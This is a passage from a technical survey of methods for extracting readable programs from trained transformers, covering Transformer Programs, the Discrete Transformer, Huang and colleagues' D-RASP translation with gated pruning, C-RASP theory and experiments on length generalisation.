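| Correct count of the 4s | −8.584 | −1.445 |
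| Everything else | 15.894 | 15.797 |
| Total | 7.310 | 14.353 |

The program counts the 4s correctly, but the classifier's weights turn that count into strong evidence against the right answer. Lee and colleagues could explain this error completely but did not recover the algorithm the program uses to rank tokens.

### The Discrete Transformer

Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Weights to Code*, aim for short programs made of arithmetic. In their *Discrete Transformer*, every variable is a single number. A head copies a number from one position, a small feed-forward unit combines two numbers, and the output is a weighted sum of all the variables. Training again starts with mixtures and lowers the temperature, here from 10 to 0.1. The sampling also shifts gradually from softmax to sparsemax, a similar function that can make weights exactly zero. Extraction then has three steps:

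1. Record where each head attends on validation data and test two hypotheses: that it looks a fixed number of positions back, or that it picks the largest or smallest number in a recent window.
2. Record each feed-forward unit's inputs and outputs, and use *symbolic regression*, a search over formulas, to find a short one that fits.
3. Start from the output, drop variables with very small weights, and replace the others with their rules until only the inputs remain.

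One task is to output 1 if the last two bits differ and 0 otherwise. With two identical heads merged, the extracted program is:

```
prev   = the bit one position back
m      = 3.57 * (prev - 0.41) * (x - 0.41) - 0.61
output = -0.56 * m + 0.17 * x + 0.17 * prev
```

Multiplying this out gives x + prev − 2 × x × prev, up to rounding, which is an exact formula for the task.

Zhang and colleagues compare the Discrete Transformer with MIPS, a method from *Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024). MIPS trains a small recurrent network, converts its hidden vectors into integers or bits, and fits formulas to the transitions between them. On 24 tasks with whole-number answers, MIPS produced a perfect program for 21 and the Discrete Transformer for 20. Both failed on division by 3, a magnetism simulation and balanced parentheses, and the Discrete Transformer's program for binary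 addition was only 99 percent accurate. MIPS cannot handle continuous values, but the Discrete Transformer produced accurate programs for five further tasks that use them, such as a moving average.

The comparison uses fairly easy tasks. Michaud and colleagues started with 62 tasks, all of which their networks learned perfectly, and MIPS solved 32 of them. The newer benchmark leaves out tasks whose rules the symbolic regression cannot express and includes only three that MIPS failed to solve.

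The successes include Parity, which ordinary transformers learn poorly. But for tasks that require a running state, Zhang and colleagues include the earlier answers in the input, so the network only needs to combine the previous answer with the next bit, much as a two-state DFA does. The programs also depend on the input length, which is fixed at ten. For example, the running-sum program adds the previous answer to the number nine positions back, which is the next input only if there are ten inputs. At any other length it would add the wrong number, whereas a DFA for Parity works at every length.

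### What the constraints buy and what they cost

A finished Transformer Program and its Python code compute the same function, so there is no need to estimate fidelity. This guarantee covers only the final network, after every mixture has become a single choice. Partway through training on addition, one of Lee and colleagues' models got 90.50 percent of complete answers right, while the program extracted from it at that point got 14.16 percent. On the double histogram, five models exceeded 99.89 percent while they still used mixtures, but only one kept a perfect score to the end.

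The Discrete Transformer has no such guarantee, because its extraction fits rules and formulas to recorded data. Zhang and colleagues report an error for each program as a measure of fidelity, but it appears to measure correctness. On division by 3, for example, the program's error is 0.469, which is the square root of the network's training loss of 0.220. If the error measured fidelity, it would be close to zero for a program that faithfully copied the network's mistakes. The difference hardly matters where the network is almost perfect, but on the failed tasks the programs' fidelity is unknown.

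The constraints also limit what a network can do. Heads that copy from a single position cannot average over many, so Zhang and colleagues had to let a head keep its soft attention weights to compute a running mean, a task that takes only a couple of lines in RASP. On some language tasks, the constraints do little harm. Friedman and colleagues trained models to find names of people, places and organisations in news sentences of up to about 30 words. A Transformer Program scored 76.1 on F1, which penalises both missed names and false alarms, compared with 70.5 for a small standard transformer. Neither had the large-scale pretraining of a modern language model.

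These drawbacks may be acceptable to someone who needs a small model with checkable code, but the programs are much less useful for understanding an existing model, because a network's design influences which algorithm it learns. Zhang and colleagues showed this with the task of finding the larger of the last two numbers. Their network normally learned to do this in a feed-forward unit, which subtracted the earlier number from the later one and, if the result was positive, added it to the earlier number. When they removed the feed-forward units, the network learned an attention head that picks out the larger number directly. Both programs are correct, but neither is good evidence of how an ordinary transformer trained on the same data would find the answer.

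## Translating an ordinary transformer into a RASP program

Huang and colleagues start with a GPT-2-type transformer, trained in the usual way and free to learn any algorithm. They first translate its weights into a program that computes the same function, written in D-RASP, their own dialect of RASP. This program is usually far too long to read, so they then delete and simplify lines while checking that the predictions stay the same. Only the translation is exact, and its exactness depends on an assumption about layer normalisation.

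### The language

A D-RASP program starts from two variables, `token` and `pos`. At each position, `token` holds a vector with a 1 for the token there and a 0 for every other token in the vocabulary, and `pos` does the same for the position's number. Four operations build everything else:

- `select(q=u, k=v, op=A)` scores every pair of positions. The score that position i gives to position s is u(i)ᵀ A v(s). If u and v are both `token`, this is a single entry of the table A, in the row for the token at i and the column for the token at s. A shorter form scores the keys alone, whatever the query.
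- `aggregate(s=..., v=w)` adds up one or more of these score tables, applies a softmax over the current and earlier positions, and uses the resulting weights to average w.
- `element_wise_op` applies any function to the variables at each position separately.
- `project(inp=v, op=A)` multiplies a variable by a table to give one logit per token.

The program adds up all the logits. It then applies a softmax to predict the next token, or a sigmoid to each token separately if several tokens may follow.

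D-RASP uses graded attention weights, whereas the RASP of Weiss and colleagues uses true-or-false selections. A table of zeros gives a uniform average, and a table with very large entries one step off the diagonal makes each position attend only to the previous position.

This program finds the most frequent letter in a string:

```
a1         = aggregate(s=[], v=token)
logits1    = project(inp=a1, op=(inp==out))
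prediction = softmax(logits1)
```

Huang and colleagues illustrate the program with the string "obro", placed between a start marker and a separator. At the separator, `a1` is 2/6 for o and 1/6 for b, r and each marker. The second line uses the letters' shares as logits and ignores the markers, so the program predicts o.

### Rewriting one layer

Leave layer normalisation aside for the moment. Let E be the matrix of token embeddings and P the matrix of position vectors. Before the first layer, the residual stream at position i is E·token(i) + P·pos(i). An attention head with query matrix Q and key matrix K gives position s the score

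(E·token(i) + P·pos(i))ᵀ QᵀK (E·token(s) + P·pos(s)).

Multiplying this out gives four terms, and each is a `select` with its own table:

| Query | Key | Table | An entry gives the score for |
|---|---|---|---|
| `token` | `token` | EᵀQᵀKE | one token attending to another |
| `token` | `pos` | EᵀQᵀKP | a token attending to a position |
| `pos` | `token` | PᵀQᵀKE | a position attending to a token |
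| `pos` | `pos` | PᵀQᵀKP | one position attending to another |

The tables are much easier to read than the weights. In a model with vectors of length 256, QᵀK has 65,536 entries, and its rows and columns have no obvious meaning. For the 26 letters, EᵀQᵀKE has 676 entries, each labelled with a pair of letters.

The head then uses its attention weights to average the vectors V(E·token(s) + P·pos(s)), where V is its value matrix. V, E and P are the same at every position, so the program can average `token` and `pos` first and multiply by the matrices later. This gives two new variables: `a1`, a weighted histogram of the tokens the head attended to, and `a2`, a weighted histogram of their positions. The feed-forward layer reads `token`, `pos`, `a1` and `a2` and produces a fifth variable, `m`. With U as the unembedding matrix, the logits are

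UE·token + UP·pos + UVE·a1 + UVP·a2 + U·m.

Each term is one `project` line. A transformer with one layer and one head therefore becomes a 13-line program: four `select`, two `aggregate`, one `element_wise_op`, five `project` and the final softmax.

Deeper layers repeat the procedure with more variables. Each variable stands for one path through the residual stream, such as "tokens, averaged by head 1 of layer 1, then averaged again by head 3 of layer 2", and the product of the value matrices along that path goes into the variable's tables. Translations from the theoretical literature usually write one logical formula for each dimension of the residual stream, but individual dimensions are rarely meaningful. The length of the D-RASP program doesn't depend on the number of dimensions.

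### The theorem and its assumption

GPT-2 applies *layer normalisation* to the residual stream before every attention and feed-forward layer and again before the unembedding. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of a vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. It isn't linear, because doubling the input doesn't double the output. Without the scale and shift, for example, it turns both (1, −1) and (2, −2) into (1, −1). The divisor depends on the whole stream, so the effect of each path depends on all the others, and the attention score no longer splits into separate terms.

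Huang and colleagues therefore assume that a constant can replace the divisor without changing the model's output, which they call the *linear layer norm assumption*. Each normalisation is then a fixed matrix plus a shift, and the program can absorb both. They prove that every GPT-2-style transformer that satisfies the assumption exactly has a D-RASP program with the same output on every input, and that the program follows directly from the weights. To prove this, they show layer by layer that the residual stream is always a sum of the program's variables, each multiplied by a fixed matrix. The theorem covers models that add a position vector once, at the input, but most newer language models handle positions differently.

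Some of the support for the assumption comes from experiments on GPT-2. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) replaced the divisors in four sizes of GPT-2 with constants. Replacing them all at once ruined the models, so they did it one at a time and trained the model a little after each step. On filtered web text, the final models' loss was only 0.03 to 0.10 higher than that of the best comparison model. But constant divisors can fail badly on a few inputs. On the unfiltered version of the same text, a very small number of sequences raised the largest model's average loss from 2.4 to 130. *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers* (2026) describes a smoother procedure that fades out all the internal normalisations together and reaches similar losses, but it keeps the final normalisation.

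These experiments show that further training can make GPT-2 approximately satisfy the assumption, but they don't show that GPT-2 satisfies it without that training. Huang and colleagues use a harder test, in which they leave the transformer's weights unchanged and train only the replacement constants. They count the assumption as holding if the simplified model agrees with the original on at least 90 percent of inputs. They respond to the objection that the assumption limits their method by arguing that most models that fail it contain no short program anyway. Five of their models for formal languages are exceptions, because they fail the test but work well on long inputs.

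### Why the literal program is so long

Every head turns each existing variable into a new one, so four heads multiply the number of variables by five. Huang and colleagues also split each feed-forward layer into one operation per input, which doubles the number again. Each head in the next layer then needs a `select` line for every pair of variables. For a model with four heads per layer, the counts are:

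| Layer | Variables at its start | `select` lines | `aggregate` lines | Feed-forward lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 16 | 8 | 10 |
| 2 | 20 | 1,600 | 80 | 100 |
| 3 | 200 | 160,000 | 800 | 1,000 |
| 4 | 2,000 | 16,000,000 | 8,000 | 10,000 |

The output needs one `project` line per variable plus two final lines. The total is 56 lines for a one-layer model and 16,201,616 for a four-layer model. Splitting the feed-forward layers accounts for much of this and is not part of the exact translation. If they are left whole, as in the theorem, the totals are 38 and 331,700 lines. The growth is still exponential, and the four-layer program is still too long to read.

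### Pruning with trainable gates

Huang and colleagues avoid writing out the long program by starting with the connections between the transformer's components, such as the one from a head in layer 1 to the key input of a head in layer 3. The four-layer model has only 532 of these connections, and cutting one removes every path that runs through it.

Each connection has a *gate*, a number between 0 and 1 that gives the probability of keeping it. Training adjusts all the gates together to minimise

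(difference between the two models' predictions) + λ × (expected number of connections kept).

The difference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the pruned model's probabilities are from the original's. A larger λ gives a shorter but usually less faithful program. When a gate closes, the receiving component gets a constant vector instead of the sender's output. This vector is the same for all inputs and positions, so it carries no information about the string, and it is trained to do as little damage as possible. Li and Janson developed this technique in 2024 to find the parts of a network that matter for a behaviour. The constants for layer normalisation are trained in the same runs.

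A second round expands the surviving connections into separate paths and prunes those paths, and a third prunes individual `select` lines. By then, few enough candidates remain for the expansion to be manageable. Huang and colleagues repeat the process with many values of λ and keep the shortest program that still agrees with the transformer on at least 90 percent of inputs. For the task of finding the most frequent letter, the 56-line and 16-million-line translations both shrink to three lines.

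Huang and colleagues distinguish the resulting program from an ordinary *circuit*, a set of important connections that researchers usually find for one input template. A program line applies to all positions at once. In a copying task, the token to copy may be anywhere in the input, so a circuit defined over positions needs a connection from every position, while the program needs only one `aggregate`.

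### Replacing what remains

Pruning leaves feed-forward operations and tables of numbers, both of which may be hard to interpret. Splitting feed-forward layers during pruning makes the operations easier to interpret. A layer that reads `token` and `a1` becomes a sum f(token) + g(a1), where f and g are small new networks trained to preserve the model's output. The function that outputs 1 when two bits differ and 0 when they match can't be split this way, because f(0) + g(0) and f(1) + g(1) would both have to be 0, while f(0) + g(1) and f(1) + g(0) would both have to be 1. The first two sums would then total 0 and the last two would total 2, but both totals add the same four terms, so they must be equal. Where splitting fails, Huang and colleagues keep the layer whole.

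They then try to replace each feed-forward operation with a *primitive*, a simple function from a library they wrote by hand. One primitive returns its input unchanged, another puts a 1 at the largest entry and 0 elsewhere, and a third checks whether nearly all the weight lies on a single token. To test a primitive, they record 20,000 inputs and outputs of the operation and fit the matrix that best turns the primitive's output into the recorded output. If the program still matches the transformer closely enough with the primitive substituted, they keep the primitive and fold the matrix into later tables.

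The library of primitives for tables includes "the same token", "k positions back", "every k-th position", "the separator" and "all equal". A table without a matching primitive gets another 2,000 steps of training, which pushes its entries towards zero and then towards whole numbers.

Even so, only 34 percent of the `select` operations, 30 percent of the `project` operations and 19 percent of the feed-forward operations in the published programs have primitives. A person has to interpret the rest from heatmaps. For a feed-forward operation, the pipeline shows sample inputs and the tokens that each input makes more or less likely, or the pairs of positions that it causes to attend to each other. The pipeline follows the operation's output along the surviving path to the end. The common shortcut of multiplying a component's output directly by the unembedding matrix can mislead when the component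 affects the prediction mainly through a later head. The method is unreliable when one unexplained feed-forward operation feeds another through a head that averages several positions, because the effect of the average may not equal the average of the effects. The pipeline prints a warning in this case.

### How strict match accuracy is

Match accuracy is the share of inputs on which the program agrees with the transformer at every position scored in training. Huang and colleagues measure it on random inputs of up to 150 tokens, three times the maximum length in training. For tasks such as sorting, only the positions after the separator count. For formal languages, the program must agree with the transformer at every position about which tokens may come next.

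The 90 percent threshold, which Huang and colleagues say they chose by common sense, is therefore harder to meet on some tasks than on others. Sorting 70 numbers takes 71 predictions, including the end symbol, and the program must agree on all of them. The most-frequent-letter task has only one answer per input, so a program could get one answer in ten wrong and still pass.

The finished program can stand in for the transformer's choices, but not for its probabilities. Its primitive tables use entries of 10,000 to imitate hard choices. In the "obro" example, this gives o a logit of about 3,333 and b about 1,667, so the program is almost certain of o, however confident the transformer was. When one next token is expected, match accuracy also depends only on the top prediction.

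Huang and colleagues judge success after pruning, before they insert the primitives. Across the successful programs, match accuracy averaged 93 percent after the first round of pruning and 95 percent at the end. But a table can be replaced as long as the program keeps 95 percent of the match accuracy it had after pruning, so an individual program may end below 90 percent. Two of the published programs did, with one falling from 92 to 80 percent and another from 94 to 86.

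### What comes from the weights and what is refitted

| Part of the finished program | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| The available paths, heads and operations | The transformer's structure |
| The choice of lines to keep | Gates trained to match the transformer's predictions |
| Constants for layer normalisation and deleted inputs | Trained together with the gates |
| Split feed-forward operations | New networks trained to match the transformer's outputs |
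| Primitives | A handmade library, checked by match accuracy |
| Tables without a primitive | Products of the weights, then trained further on the task |

The theorem's guarantee therefore doesn't cover the program that a person reads. That program's fidelity has to be measured, like that of an automaton extracted with queries. But each `aggregate` line still names the layer and head it came from, so an experimenter can test what that head does.

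The last row of the table needs the most caution. When Huang and colleagues train the leftover tables further, they minimise the original task loss, which measures how well the program solves the task rather than how well it copies the network. A separate check on match accuracy stops the training if the program drifts too far from the transformer. The two goals hardly differ for a transformer that has nearly mastered its task. In the program for brackets nested up to 12 deep, the final steps raised correctness from 92 to 100 percent and match accuracy from 92 to 99 percent. But if a transformer makes systematic mistakes, the same training could remove them from the program and make it less faithful. For one copying model, Huang and colleagues compare the primitive tables with versions that they only trained and rounded. Both show the same diagonal patterns, so here the primitives seem to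 have tidied the tables without changing what they do.

Matching outputs also doesn't establish which of several programs the network runs. *Same Function, Different Mechanism* (2026) describes two RASP programs that detect an a followed by a b. One uses a single joint rule, and the other checks "the previous letter is a" and "this letter is b" separately. Compiled into transformers, they agree at all 98 positions of the 30 strings of a's and b's with one to four letters, so match accuracy could not distinguish them. Huang and colleagues' pruning does not rely on outputs alone, since it starts from the network's weights and can keep only paths that exist in the network, but the refitted parts are not constrained in this way.

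Other researchers aim for proofs instead of measurements. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) mentions two examples. Gross and co-authors use an explanation of a small model to prove a lower bound on its accuracy. Hadad and co-authors verify that part of a network agrees with the whole network over a continuous region of inputs. Neither approach has yet scaled to large transformers.

### The link to C-RASP

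Much of the theory about what transformers can learn uses a simpler dialect. Yang and Chiang (2024), in *Counting Like Transformers*, define *C-RASP*, whose programs can count how many positions so far have some property, add, subtract and compare counts, and combine the true-or-false results. To check brackets of one type, a C-RASP program counts the opening and closing brackets and records a violation wherever more have closed than opened. On the string "())(" it computes:

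| | ( | ) | ) | ( |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening brackets so far | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Closing brackets so far | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Violation here? | no | no | yes | no |
| Violations so far | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The final counts are equal, but there has been one violation, so the program rejects the string.

Huang and colleagues prove that D-RASP, which works with real numbers and weighted averages, defines the same functions as C-RASP, which works by counting, under three conditions: the D-RASP program doesn't use `pos`, it rounds its results to a fixed number of bits, and every table entry is either minus infinity or the logarithm of a positive fraction. The last condition makes the attention weights ratios of whole numbers. Suppose a head gives each `a` the score log 2 and each `b` the score 0, so that an `a` weighs twice as much as a `b`. If there are A `a`s and B `b`s, the weighted share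 of `a` is 2A/(2A + B). This is at least one half exactly when 2A ≥ B, which C-RASP can check by counting. In the other direction, a D-RASP program can test whether A ≥ B by giving each `a` the value 1 and each `b` the value −1, taking a uniform average, and checking its sign.

Huang and colleagues' theorem doesn't cover programs that use positions, including those that attend to the previous token. They note that many of their position tables resemble the additions theorists have made to C-RASP to handle positions.

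*Knee-Deep in C-RASP* (Yang, Cadilhac and Chiang, 2025) proves that k-layer transformers without position vectors recognise the same languages as C-RASP programs whose counts are nested k deep, provided that the transformers round their numbers everywhere except inside attention. The theory predicts that one layer is enough for strings made of three alternating blocks of a's and b's, and that each further block needs another layer. In experiments, one-layer transformers scored 100 percent with three blocks and 22 percent with four, while two-layer transformers scored 100 percent with four and 51 percent with five.

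The exact correspondence depends on how one defines limited precision. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) reports a link between fixed-precision transformers and a fragment of C-RASP in which programs can add counts but not subtract them. For strings up to a given length, the fragment can express everything full C-RASP can, although its formulas may be longer.

C-RASP matters here mainly because it predicts which tasks transformers can learn on short strings and then perform on longer ones. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024) found that it predicted this much better than older measures of a language's complexity, such as dot-depth. Transformers succeeded on a language of dot-depth 12 but failed on one of dot-depth 2. The prediction also has a mathematical guarantee, but *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers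 (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) notes that it assumes idealised learning, in which models trained on longer and longer strings settle on one algorithm. The guarantee concerns whether a transformer gives the right answers on long inputs. Huang and colleagues use extraction to test the further conjecture that transformers that answer correctly on long inputs do so by running a short program.

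## Which trained transformers yield short programs

To test whether transformers that work on long inputs do so by running short programs, Huang and colleagues needed some models that work on long inputs and some that don't. They trained small GPT-2-type transformers on 11 algorithmic tasks, such as sorting and copying, and on 17 formal languages. Training inputs were up to about 50 long, and the tests for *length generalisation* used lengths of 51 to 100 and 101 to 150. During training, each input started at a random position number, so that the model also learned the position vectors it would need for longer inputs.

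For each task they tried all 108 combinations of a few settings for layers, heads, vector length, learning rate and dropout, and kept the model that did best on long inputs. They count a model as generalising if it gets at least 90 percent of inputs of length 101 to 150 entirely right.

### Three extracted programs

The program for the most frequent letter is the three-line one that predicted o for "obro". None of its lines depends on the string's length. If the most frequent letter appears just once more than the runner-up in a string of 150 letters between two markers, its share is only 1/152 larger. The program multiplies the shares by 10,000, so that letter's logit is still about 66 higher.

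Copying a string in which no token repeats takes seven lines:

```
s1         = select(q=pos, k=pos, op=(k==q-1))
a1         = aggregate(s=s1, v=token)
s2         = select(q=token, k=a1, op=(k==q))
a2         = aggregate(s=s2, v=token)
logits1    = project(inp=a2, op=(inp==out))
logits2    = project(op=b)
prediction = softmax(logits1 + logits2)
```

The first two lines store at every position the token just before it. Line 3 compares the current token with these stored tokens and so finds the position that follows an earlier occurrence of the current token. Line 4 fetches the token at that position, and line 5 proposes it as the next output. Line 6 adds a constant that favours the end symbol, which decides the outcome only when line 5 has no ordinary token to propose. At the separator, line 3 follows a special rule and looks for the position after the start marker. For the input 1 3 4 2,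 the program works as follows:

| Current token | Position that line 3 finds | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Separator | The 1, which follows the start marker | 1 |
| 1 | The 3, which follows the 1 | 3 |
| 3 | The 4 | 4 |
| 4 | The 2 | 2 |
| 2 | The separator, which follows the 2 | End symbol |

Repeated tokens break this method. In the string 1 3 1 4, both the 3 and the 4 follow a 1, so the last token alone does not determine what to output next. If only pairs of neighbouring tokens are unique, the extracted programs match the last two tokens instead of one. The seven-line program is an *induction head*, a pattern that Olsson and co-authors described in language models in 2022. Researchers had proposed it as the RASP solution for this task before it was extracted from a trained model, so this extraction confirmed a prediction.

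In the program for brackets nested at most four deep, `a` is the opening bracket and `b` the closing one:

```
a1         = aggregate(s=[], v=token)
new_a1     = element_wise_op(a1)
logits1    = project(inp=new_a1, op=(inp==out))
prediction = sigmoid(logits1)
```

Line 1 computes a histogram again. Line 2 turns it into one number for each symbol that might come next, line 3 passes these numbers on as logits, and line 4 permits every symbol whose logit is positive. The current depth is the number of a's minus the number of b's, but the histogram contains shares, not counts. The start marker makes up for this. It occurs exactly once, so its share is the amount that one symbol contributes. The rules are:

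- An a may follow if the share of a minus the share of b is less than four times the share of the start marker.
- A b may follow if the share of a is greater than the share of b.
- The string may end if the two shares are equal.

On the string aaaabbbb, these rules give:

| Prefix | Start marker | a | b | a may follow | b may follow | May end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | 1 | 0 | 0 | yes | no | yes |
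| a | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | yes | yes | no |
| aaa | 1/4 | 3/4 | 0 | yes | yes | no |
| aaaa | 1/5 | 4/5 | 0 | no | yes | no |
| aaaab | 1/6 | 4/6 | 1/6 | yes | yes | no |
| aaaabbbb | 1/9 | 4/9 | 4/9 | yes | no | yes |

The rules are Huang and colleagues' interpretation of line 2, a small neural network that no primitive could replace. They inferred the rules from sample inputs. Given the shares for aaaa, for instance, the network assigns logits of −9.6 to a, 6.2 to b and −9.1 to the end symbol. The rules hold at any length, but the network may not follow them on long strings, where one level of depth changes the difference between the shares very little. The change is less than 0.01 in a string of 150 brackets, the longest tested, and about 0.0001 in a string of 10,000. A six-state DFA can recognize the same language at any length.

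The programs for depths 2 and 12 are longer, with 9 and 14 lines. In both, a head gives different weights to a and b, and other lines have to correct for this. Huang and colleagues note that this imbalance may cause errors on much longer strings, although the depth-2 program made none up to length 150.

### Success rates

| | Best model generalises | Best model does not generalise |
|---|---|---|
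| Algorithmic tasks | 8 of 8 yielded a program | 0 of 3 |
| Formal languages | 9 of 14 | 0 of 3 |

The three algorithmic tasks on which the transformers did not generalise were Parity, binary addition, and copying strings of two symbols that repeat freely. The three languages were Tomita 3, 5 and 6.

Six of the nine successes with formal languages have programs that use attention. The other three are very easy cases, because their programs use none. The program for Tomita 1 is a single line that permits the same symbols everywhere. The programs for Tomita 2 and for the language with a block of a's followed by blocks of b's, c's, d's and e's have two lines each and look up which symbols may follow the current one. We learn little from these three programs about how transformers combine information from different positions.

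The five generalising models without a program all had perfect accuracy at every tested length. Their languages were:

- Tomita 4, which forbids 000
- brackets nested at most three deep
- (aaaa)*
- (abab)*
- {0,1,2}\*02\*, which contains the strings whose last symbol other than 2 is a 0

All five failed the test of the linear layer norm assumption, which replaces the divisors in layer normalisation with constants. For the models that failed this test, Huang and colleagues also tried pruning with normalisation left in place, but most of the models still needed many of their connections.

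Changing the 4 to a 3 in the depth-4 program gives a short program for depth 3, so the failure at depth 3 cannot be due to the lack of one. Huang and colleagues report on only one depth-3 model, which has a single head and vectors of length 16. That model must use layer normalisation in some way that a constant cannot reproduce. Another model with the same accuracy might have yielded a program.

### The length-generalisation conjecture

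Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023) conjectured in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* that transformers tend to generalise to longer inputs on tasks that have a short program in RASP-L, a restricted version of RASP. Their experiments on various algorithmic tasks agreed with this. They also applied the conjecture to Parity and addition, getting transformers to generalise by rewriting the tasks so that they had short programs. Huang and colleagues (2025) made the conjecture more precise by replacing RASP-L with C-RASP, the counting dialect.

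*Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (Yang, Veseli and colleagues, 2026) then characterised exactly which regular languages C-RASP can express, and gave an algorithm that decides this for any regular language. The expressible languages include the bounded Dyck languages. In experiments, the result predicted length generalisation better than any earlier classification. For example, the strings built from the blocks ab and bbaa and those built from ab and aabb have very similar DFAs, but transformers generalise far better on one language than on the other.

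Plain C-RASP assumes a fixed alphabet. The sorting and copying tasks of Huang and colleagues don't fit this assumption, because they use as many different numbers as there are positions in the longest test input. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* describes an extension, C\*-RASP, whose alphabet can grow.

The conjecture's restriction to short programs matters. For example, C-RASP can express the language of strings with an even number of a's and at most 50 of them by listing the permitted counts 0, 2, 4 and so on up to 50, but transformers fail to generalise on it. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* offers an explanation. For a limit of k, the program's length is polynomial in k, and the number of training strings that might be needed is exponential in k. A program that checks for more than k a's needs to store only the number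 k, which takes about log k bits, so the bound on training strings is polynomial in k. In the paper's experiments, transformers generalised much better on languages of this second kind.

Learning a short program can also require long training strings. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026) gives the example of a program that accepts only the string of exactly n a's. For n = 1,000, the program has to store a ten-bit number, but a learner that has seen only shorter strings cannot distinguish this program from one that rejects everything.

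*How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) also questions whether a large transformer can easily learn a short program, even if one exists, because training starts from random weights that mix many computations together.

### How far the results support it

The best evidence that generalising transformers run short programs comes from comparing models trained on the same task. For copying distinct tokens, a model with two layers and one head was right on 99.1 percent of inputs at lengths 101 to 150, and it yielded a program. A model with four layers and four heads was also perfect up to length 50, but its accuracy fell to 8.3 percent at lengths 51 to 100 and to zero beyond that. It yielded no program. The task has a short program, so the difference must lie in what the two models learned. Reversing a string and copying with unique pairs gave the same pattern.

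However, the test is harder for models that don't generalise. A program has to match the transformer on inputs of up to 150 tokens, and these models make erratic mistakes on the longer inputs that no short program is likely to reproduce. Huang and colleagues tested the effect of this on six models that were at least 99.4 percent accurate up to length 50 but poor at lengths 101 to 150. When they required a match only up to length 50, extraction worked for three of the six. For the other three, replacing the divisors with constants still reduced match accuracy to almost zero. So some models get correct answers in ways that are hard to extract, but the choice of test lengths accounts for part of the gap between the two groups.

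Nearly all the failures happen when constants replace the layer normalisation divisors. The tables therefore mainly show that generalising models can usually do without true layer normalisation and that other models usually cannot. This fits the idea that generalising models are simpler, but a model could also run a short algorithm that uses normalisation as a step, and D-RASP has no operation for that. The change can come late in training. A checkpoint of one copying model was 99.9 percent accurate on short inputs and 81 percent accurate on the longest ones but failed the test, and the finished model from the same run passed.

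The counts also depend on the 90 percent cutoff. The Tomita 3 model was 88.3 percent accurate on the longest strings, so it counts as not generalising. With a cutoff of 85 percent, extraction would have succeeded for 9 of 15 generalising languages.

Random test strings can make a model look better than it is. No C-RASP program exists for {0,1,2}\*02\*, which is equivalent to the *flip-flop* task, so the conjecture predicts that transformers will not generalise on it. The model nevertheless scored 100 percent at all lengths. Huang and colleagues suggest that their test set was too easy, because other researchers found errors using strings designed to be difficult. A model can usually decide whether a string belongs to this language by looking at its last few symbols. If all three symbols are equally likely, only about one in 600 strings of length 150 contains ten 2s in a row, so a model that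 looked back ten places would almost never make a mistake. The failed extraction fits the theory better than the perfect score does. Match accuracy also depends on random inputs, so a program and a transformer could differ on rare strings.

Huang and colleagues chose each task's main model for its performance on long inputs. Their results show that some transformers trained in the usual way run short programs, but not that a typical one does.

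### Different seeds and pruning strengths

Huang and colleagues trained ten models for each of the eight algorithmic tasks, changing only the random seed, to see how much the results depend on chance.

| Task | Models that generalised | Models that yielded a program | Different programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most frequent letter | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| More frequent bit | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| More frequent bit in three interleaved strings | 0 | 2 | 2 |
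| Count from one number to another | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sort distinct numbers | 10 | 10 | 2 |
| Copy, distinct tokens | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| Copy, distinct pairs | 10 | 7 | 4 |
| Reverse, distinct tokens | 8 | 9 | 4 |

Of the 80 models, 56 generalised and 56 yielded a program, but at least three generalised without yielding a program and at least three yielded one without generalising. Among the algorithmic models chosen for the main results, the models that generalised were exactly those that yielded programs, but across all 80 this is only a strong tendency. Some of the exceptions may be models just below the cutoff for generalising, since a program can faithfully copy a model that is right on 85 percent of long inputs. The counting task also shows that selecting models can affect the results, because nine of its ten models failed to generalise.

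Programs varied less than the networks they came from. Pruning left seven different sets of connections in the ten models for the most-frequent-letter task, but all ten gave the same program, because the program does not depend on which head computes the histogram. When two models for a task kept the same connections, Huang and colleagues compared the numbers in the models' tables. The average correlation was at least 0.94 for finding the more frequent bit, sorting and copying distinct tokens, but only 0.67 for reversing.

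They also varied the pruning strength for 21 models and looked at every run with a match accuracy above 90 percent. For 10 models, all these runs gave the published program. For 17, including those 10, every run kept either a subset or a superset of the published connections. For each of the remaining four, at least one run kept a set that was neither, so the pruning strength can change which algorithm a reader sees for those models.

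### Other position encodings and language models

Huang and colleagues used GPT-2's position vectors because the theory of length generalisation is most developed for them. Their method also covers models without position vectors, and several of the extracted programs, including those for the most frequent letter and for depth-4 brackets, never use `pos`. *On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans* (2026) proves a length-generalisation guarantee for C\*-RASP programs. The guarantee applies to models without position vectors if the program ignores positions, and to models with GPT-2's kind if the program uses them.

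No one seems to have independently replicated the study so far, or extended it to other position encodings or to pretrained language models. In the slides for their conference talk, Huang and colleagues say that a language model as a whole probably has no short program, since it learns grammar, facts and many separate tasks from its training data. They think it may contain short programs for individual tasks. The main reason to expect this is that researchers have found induction heads in large language models. Isolating such a program would require choosing inputs that exercise only one task and then pruning a network far larger than any in these experiments.

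## What an extracted automaton or program says about the mechanism

Suppose two networks both solve Parity perfectly. The first reads a string one symbol at a time and keeps a single bit, which it flips at every 1. The second counts all the 1s at once and then checks whether the total is odd. They accept the same strings, so by the Myhill–Nerode theorem they have the same minimal DFA, and a successful run of L* returns this two-state DFA for both. The DFA correctly describes what each network computes, but only the first network computes it the way the DFA does.

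Black-box queries can't distinguish these networks, no matter how many are run. Partitioning the activations, as Weiss and colleagues and Adriaensen and Maene do, doesn't help either, because the partition only guides the search for counterexamples. If the final DFA matches the network exactly, it is the same DFA whatever partition was used. The partition's cells become evidence about the mechanism only when someone tests them directly as candidates for the network's internal states.

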